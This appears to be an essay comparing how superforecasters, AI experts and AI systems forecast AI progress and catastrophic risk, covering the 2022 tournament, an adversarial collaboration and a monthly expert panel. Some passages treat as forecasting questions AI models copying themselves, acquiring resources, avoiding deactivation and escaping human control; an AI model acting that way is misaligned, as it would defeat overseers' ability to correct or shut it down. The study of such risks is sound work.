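| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

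The respondents forecast the benchmarks well, and they were much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. Later respondents had some advantage because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey opened. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where Epoch AI thinks some people went wrong by not extending the existing trend. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the results are no reason to prefer either group's view of the longer term.

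Progress since then has again been faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and he estimated that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. This is the same order as in the 2022 tournament, but the people who expected the most progress will always score well when progress is rapid, whether or not they knew more.

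Specialists and company heads have also made famous errors in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the first five predictions it settled. One was a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Another was Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, quoted in Marcus's *Review of past predictions* (2025). The site chooses the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about specialists in general. But Hinton's error shows that a person can understand a technology very well and still misjudge what it will do to a profession.

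A count of hits and misses is hard to interpret without the forecaster's probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a good record if its writers gave each prediction an even chance, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were safe, such as the prediction that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year. If he was 95% sure of something that the crowd thought 90% likely, being right should raise his weight relative to the crowd's by only about 6%.

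Specialists who publish numerical forecasts are easier to assess. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and writes Planned Obsolescence, ranked third among the 421 people in the survey for 2025. But she overestimated almost every benchmark result and underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

For 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should manage about five of the ten. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI had probably managed three of the easier tasks: playing a video game as well as a ten-year-old, making a simple story game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, and OpenAI's October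 manuscripts have since strengthened that case, but AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra estimates that milestones overall are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, by contrast, overestimated the speed of AI progress in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed. Individual predictions averaged 75%, but the project preferred the lower figure because nearly half of them were about computing power. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the speed at 70% to 90%.

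Lifland's forecasts were far too slow on MATH in 2021 and somewhat too fast in 2025, so his errors are hard to attribute to a fixed bias. The pair's model gave December 2028 for AI that could outdo the best human programmers, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. More specialists could make this kind of correction. Lifland now thinks the later date looks closer to the truth.

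### Whether underestimating AI means underestimating the danger

AI can't take over the world or kill everyone until it is capable enough, so a forecaster who expects that capability too late will tend to underestimate the risk for this century. Faster progress also leaves less time to develop safeguards. The preference for things staying as they are that led superforecasters to expect slow progress on benchmarks may also make them doubt extinction.

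Some of the underestimates concern dangerous abilities. In the survey for 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" that year, and it did. Epoch AI reports that many respondents hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats. It also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts both greatly underestimated this kind of help. That is a reason to raise both groups' estimates of the risk, but not to give one group more weight relative to the other.

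But timing can explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. In the earlier illustration, the generalists gave highly capable AI a 1% chance of causing extinction once it arrived. If they became certain that it would arrive by 2100, their estimate would rise from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. To go higher, they would have to change their minds about what happens after it arrives. The tournament's follow-up survey, which fixed the arrival date for everyone, also suggested that timing explains only part of the disagreement.

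AI capability also doesn't translate predictably into effects on the world. The respondents who predicted benchmarks well in 2025 underestimated revenue by half and expected three times as much public concern about technology as polls found. These errors ran in opposite directions, so a forecaster can't simply assume that other outcomes will surprise people the way benchmarks have.

AI has reached levels that people once feared without causing a catastrophe, which is valid but very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a worried forecaster had given a 2% chance of catastrophe by now and a sceptic 0.1%. The absence of a catastrophe favours the sceptic by 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02 to 1. Most worried specialists expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so for them the ratio is even closer to 1.

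Besides forecasting the ten tasks, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. After finding that milestones were coming early, she wrote that she didn't necessarily think she should mechanically raise those figures. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

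Her caution seems right for loss of control, which depends on what AI systems try to do as well as on what they can do. It is less convincing for the automation of AI research, which is a question about capability. Even there, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. If they had all known in 2021 that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2025, their timelines would probably have moved closer together, but they could still have disagreed about whether anyone could control the AI systems that followed.

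## A structured debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Some critics of the 2022 tournament thought its participants had too little time to study the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a smaller group eight weeks to discuss only AI risk. It used adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

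### Who took part and how far they moved

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first of them. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from forecasting skill.

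The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

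Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

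After eight weeks, every sceptic was still less worried than every concerned forecaster. The gap between the groups' median forecasts shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds.

The debate probably caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments or the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out at the time. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had mistyped their first answer.

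Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap either. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

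This stubbornness also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

### Measuring what would change someone's mind

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers could then calculate the chance of catastrophe after a "no", because the chances after "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the participant's current forecast.

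The best question for bringing the groups' views closer together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the median pair on this question had the aliases Blake and Yael.

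| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap between Blake and Yael would widen to 30.3 points after a "yes" and narrow to 19.2 points after a "no". The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.2% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%, or about 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

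Even that one point depends on whose forecast of the question is right. Yael's 22.9% already reflects everything she expects to learn, so she can't expect to become less worried on average. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points if her 31.5% forecast for the question is right, but falls to 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right.

One can also measure how much each person expects to learn. The value of information is the expected improvement in a forecaster's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If p is the current forecast, c is the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts after "yes" and "no", then

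value of information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). For Yael this comes to 0.0073. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.538 to her, so the METR question provides about 1.35% of the maximum. For Blake, it provides about 0.01%.

Some questions were more informative for particular participants. If each participant learned the answer to the question most informative for them, the median concerned participant would get 5.3% of the maximum and the median sceptic 9.5%. Participants didn't estimate how they would respond to several surprises at once, so it's unclear from the study how much of the gap all the questions together would close.

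Several popular topics were nearly useless for forecasting AI risk. The median participant in each group would learn nothing about that risk from finding out whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government required tests before companies deployed AI.

Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk. A "yes" would lower the concerned group's median to 6% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters became worried. They also wanted demonstrations, and a "yes" to the METR question would raise their median tenfold, to 1%. They gave that outcome only a 1% chance, while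 the concerned group gave it 25%.

These conditional forecasts are fragile. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or more costly than the first. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe following such disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after about an hour, which was lower than their forecast without the disasters. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of increased attention from policymakers.

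### Looking for better questions

The institute also interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find more informative questions (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each interviewee named events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then named further events that would matter if the earlier ones had happened, which produced the branching sequences that the title calls "trees".

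The researchers turned these events into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters (one without the official title but with a comparable record) estimated how much the answer to each would change their own forecasts. Thirteen of the questions were compared with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

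The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, provided only 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, so their questions were easy to outscore. The scores also reflect only what eight fairly sceptical people would find informative. The experts were more interested in whether researchers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI, much like the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration.

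McCaslin and colleagues expect their questions to start resolving in 2030, and most of the collaboration's questions also run until then. A question can resolve "yes" sooner, though, and one may already have met its conditions. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving any of several famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof with Claude, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, solves one of those problems. Under the question's rules, a panel must still decide whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

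The sceptics had given "yes" a 20% chance, and the concerned group had given it 10%. By the method used earlier for the tournament's four AI surprises, a "yes" from the panel would favour the sceptics by 2 to 1. But neither group expected to learn much about the danger from the answer. The sceptics' median chance of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%.

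### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When it first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
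| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a 30% chance of a very bad outcome for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers need not be consistent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this long-run worry among sceptics. That worry is weak evidence about the risk itself, since nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, as participants in both groups admitted.

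The label "sceptic" is slightly misleading, because several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of that many deaths by 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. A government that agreed with this one sceptic about policy wouldn't need to decide which group's estimate was right.

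### Pace, precedent and the burden of proof

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

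The sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. The concerned group replied that AI could speed up its own development and act through computers and people without robots. They also thought a very capable AI would probably develop goals that put people in danger. The sceptics considered this possible but saw no compelling reason to expect it.

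The groups also started from opposite defaults. Many sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while many concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five failures, each with a 25% chance, multiplying gives a risk of 0.1%. If survival requires five successes, each with a 95% chance, multiplying gives a 77% chance of survival, or a 23% risk of extinction. These made-up figures come close to the groups' starting medians, though no single step looks unreasonable.

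Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. If a society that fails at one step is more likely to fail at the next, treating the steps as independent makes both groups' products too small. The sceptics, who multiply the chances of failure, would then underestimate the risk, and the concerned group, who multiply the chances of success, would overestimate it, so the same mistake would widen the gap between their estimates.

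Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, so they found it extraordinary to claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

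The sceptics also gave less weight to long, untested theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group had to rely on such arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has less precedent to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

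That reply would be more convincing if the organisers had picked superforecasters at random. They chose ones who had already given low estimates in the tournament, so it is less surprising that the group remained unconvinced. They also chose the other group for its concern. With only 11 people on each side and nobody undecided, the study can show what two opposed groups disagree about, but not how divided forecasters are overall or how easily an open-minded person would change their mind.

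### Averaging two world views

In the partial information model described earlier, the extremizing factor falls to 1 when everyone has the same evidence. The participants in this study had spent two months sharing theirs. Some evidence may be hard to share, such as a researcher's feel for how AI systems behave, but unshared evidence is no longer a good explanation for a gap between 0.12% and 20%.

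*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that helps narrow down the causes of disagreement. Perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors and their current probabilities are common knowledge among them. People who still disagree after sharing their evidence must therefore have different priors or fall short of perfect rationality, for example by using different methods to weigh the evidence.

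Extremizing corrects neither problem. The geometric mean of the odds for 0.12% and 20% corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 would lower this to 0.23% if the forecast is pushed away from 50%, or raise it to 6.7% if it is pushed away from 0.1%. A method that infers private evidence from the amount of disagreement would be especially misleading here, because it would treat a difference in world view as a sign of many unshared facts.

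An arithmetic mean makes more sense if someone thinks that one group reasons correctly about AI but doesn't know which. They can then weight each group's forecast by how likely they think that group is to be right.

| Credence in the concerned view | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 18.0% |

The simple average of 10.1% is therefore right only for someone who finds the two views equally credible. Someone who is sure that one group reasons badly has no reason to include its forecast, but excluding the concerned group's forecast takes a great deal of confidence. To keep the estimate below twice the sceptics' figure, one would have to be more than 99.4% sure that the sceptics were right.

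The same arithmetic gives a lot of influence to anyone with an alarming theory, so such theories shouldn't automatically be given credence. A group could raise its estimate from 20% to 90% and more than quadruple its effect on the average without learning anything. The weights should depend on how well each way of reasoning has worked on comparable questions, which this study didn't measure.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the best summary. Its example is a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and quoting only the midpoint would hide that uncertainty. For AI risk, a government could likewise ask for both estimates, 0.12% and 20%, and the assumptions behind each.

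## The monthly expert panel on AI, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a much larger and broader group than the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration. It asks the same people five or six questions about AI roughly every month. Its experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about the pace of AI progress than those in the 2022 tournament did, but it is harder to tell whether they also agree about the danger.

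### Who is on the panel

By November 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public had completed at least one survey. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruited 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The 2022 tournament had only about 30 AI experts.

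Experts receive $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The timer stopped when people left the page to look something up, so the true figures are probably higher. If effort explains why some experts forecast well, as Steinhardt suspected, the superforecasters may have an advantage on this panel.

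People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who answered the first survey had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. The researchers corrected for this by "raking", which adjusts people's weights until the sample matches the invited group on several characteristics at once. This reduced the share with ties to effective altruism to 12%, so experts with such ties counted, on average, about a third as much as those without.

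Raking barely changed the main results, which concerned AI's progress and adoption, but it can adjust only for characteristics the researchers recorded. If people joined because they found AI unusually exciting or alarming, and those feelings weren't related to their age, employer or affiliations, the weighted results would have the same bias as the unweighted ones.

### Splitting disagreement from uncertainty

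A wide spread of forecasts can mean that experts disagree or that each of them is unsure. For many quantities, the panel asks each expert for a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each person's three answers, then combine the distributions into one. The law of total variance, used earlier for the coup forecasts, splits the combined distribution's variance into the average variance of the individual distributions, which measures how unsure the experts are, and the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree.

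Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance of their distributions is 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, which adds another 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total variance. If each had a standard deviation of 5 points, disagreement would account for 80%.

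Across the panel's questions of this kind, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variance in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A government that knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half the variance, on average. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for 37%. Members of the public seem surer of their own answers, relative to how much they disagree, than experts do, though this doesn't show that they are overconfident.

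This method would be misleading for a rare yes-or-no event. Suppose half the experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and half give it 9%. The variance of the outcome is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and the variance between the experts is 0.04², or 0.0016. Disagreement would account for only about 3% of the total variance, even though half the experts think the risk is nine times as large as the other half do.

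### How the groups drew together

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the first three surveys. Of the forecasts that clearly measured AI progress, 69% showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. There were only 60 superforecasters, so the tests could have missed real differences, and a few of the differences they found were large. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

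Experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Giving computer scientists more weight than economists would therefore hardly change the panel's forecasts of progress.

In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040. It uses a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

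| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 points to 0.17, though 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The scale measures how much AI will change society, not whether the change will be good, so two people can both answer 8 and disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

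In the same survey, both groups forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though under a different definition.

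These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Without that condition, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress on software tasks. Their median date for AI reaching an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

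### Disagreement about pace and about danger

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked how likely an AI catastrophe would be under different rates of progress. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

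| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If slow progress has a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%, the figures for 2100 imply a total risk of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%. These weights are only an assumption, and they leave out the panel's "moderate" scenario. The experts' median without any assumption about pace was 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

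Readers can use this calculation to change beliefs about pace and danger separately. The middle column below keeps the experts' figures of 2% and 10%. The last column is for an imaginary sceptic who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous in each scenario.

| Chance of rapid progress | Experts' view of the danger | Sceptic's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| 25% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.6% |
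| 75% | 8% | 0.8% |

Raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 75% almost triples the risk, while adopting the sceptic's view of the danger cuts it tenfold at any pace. Even if experts and superforecasters now agree about pace, they could still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. But pace probably matters somewhat more than the table suggests, because the scenarios only cover AI up to 2030. Progress could be slow until then and very fast afterwards, and the 2% already includes that possibility.

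The panel's first survey does not provide better weights than 75% and 25%, because it asked experts to forecast a vote. They estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. An expert who is 95% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of her colleagues to call it rapid, and nobody could work out from that 20% how likely she thinks rapid progress is. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. After critics pointed out the mistake in November 2025, the institute reworded the result.

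For the catastrophe scenarios, the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still see less danger at a given pace. Superforecasters' answers about smaller disasters suggest that they don't simply consider AI safe. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 2%, so they seem to think that only about one in 30 such events would come with a catastrophe. Superforecasters may think that even less likely, as they did in 2022.

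The next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about AI's benefits under the slow and rapid scenarios. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller, so they expected the same advance in AI to have less effect on these deaths than experts did. If they reason about harm in the same way, the two groups would still partly disagree about catastrophe even if they assumed the same pace of progress.

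### Forecasts that events have tested

Several of the panel's forecasts proved too cautious within months. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, the reader added. The forecast was still too cautious, but two more solved problems are weak evidence about AI's overall progress.

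In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success in METR's tests by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

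The dates for eight-hour tasks may also be too late. Murphy and colleagues think the length of tasks AI can complete probably grows by a factor of four to ten each year. Even at fourfold growth from the May figure, it would reach eight hours around January 2027, earlier than any group's median.

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel made its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and broadly similar forecasts from superforecasters and the public. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026.

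The panel's nearer-term forecasts were close to an extrapolation from the historical record alone. One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another problem was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Many of the panellists who gave low forecasts cited this record, but it comes from a period when only people were working on the problems.

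Some low forecasts had less to do with AI's ability than with the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Several panellists thought this ruled out 2027 almost regardless of technical progress. The proof has shown that AI can help solve such a problem, but the 2027 question would still resolve "no" if the answer depended on the award itself.

The experts and superforecasters had given similar forecasts, so the proof is no reason to trust either group more. Among the experts, though, a quarter had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. By the method used earlier for the tournament's AI surprises, the proof favours anyone in the higher quarter over anyone in the lower one by at least 5 to 1. Comparing the two quarters' catastrophe forecasts would show whether the experts who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics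 also think catastrophe is more likely.

The confident forecasters were right, but not for every reason they gave. Many relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a different Millennium problem, the one about the equations of fluid flow.

### AI systems that forecast as well as superforecasters

The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, compares AI systems' forecasts of real events with those superforecasters made in 2024. In the panel's fifth survey, the median predicted year for AI to beat this 2024 baseline was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

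The institute's summary called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that this left out their reservations, which appeared in the full report. Many of those who expected an early win for AI thought it wouldn't mean much, because the human baseline was fixed in 2024, many questions rewarded access to data more than judgment, and repeated tests of many systems gave AI many chances to win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint was fair because the summary made a prediction about a benchmark sound like a judgment about the superforecasters' own profession.

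AI caught up with superforecasters sooner than any group's median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, where human judgment should matter most. The institute described this as parity rather than a win and acknowledged that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

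A contest in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time doesn't rely on an old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four individual places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind within a year about whether AI was close to skilled human forecasters, though he works with a company that builds such systems.

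The contest results also support selecting forecasters before averaging their forecasts. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, a much larger margin than the team of ten's. The comparison would be biased in favour of the smaller team if the organisers had picked its members using the same questions, but the gap is large.

AI systems that forecast accurately could give governments another opinion on the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts from four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It defines an AI catastrophe much as the panel does, and the models' median probability of one was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The panel's experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

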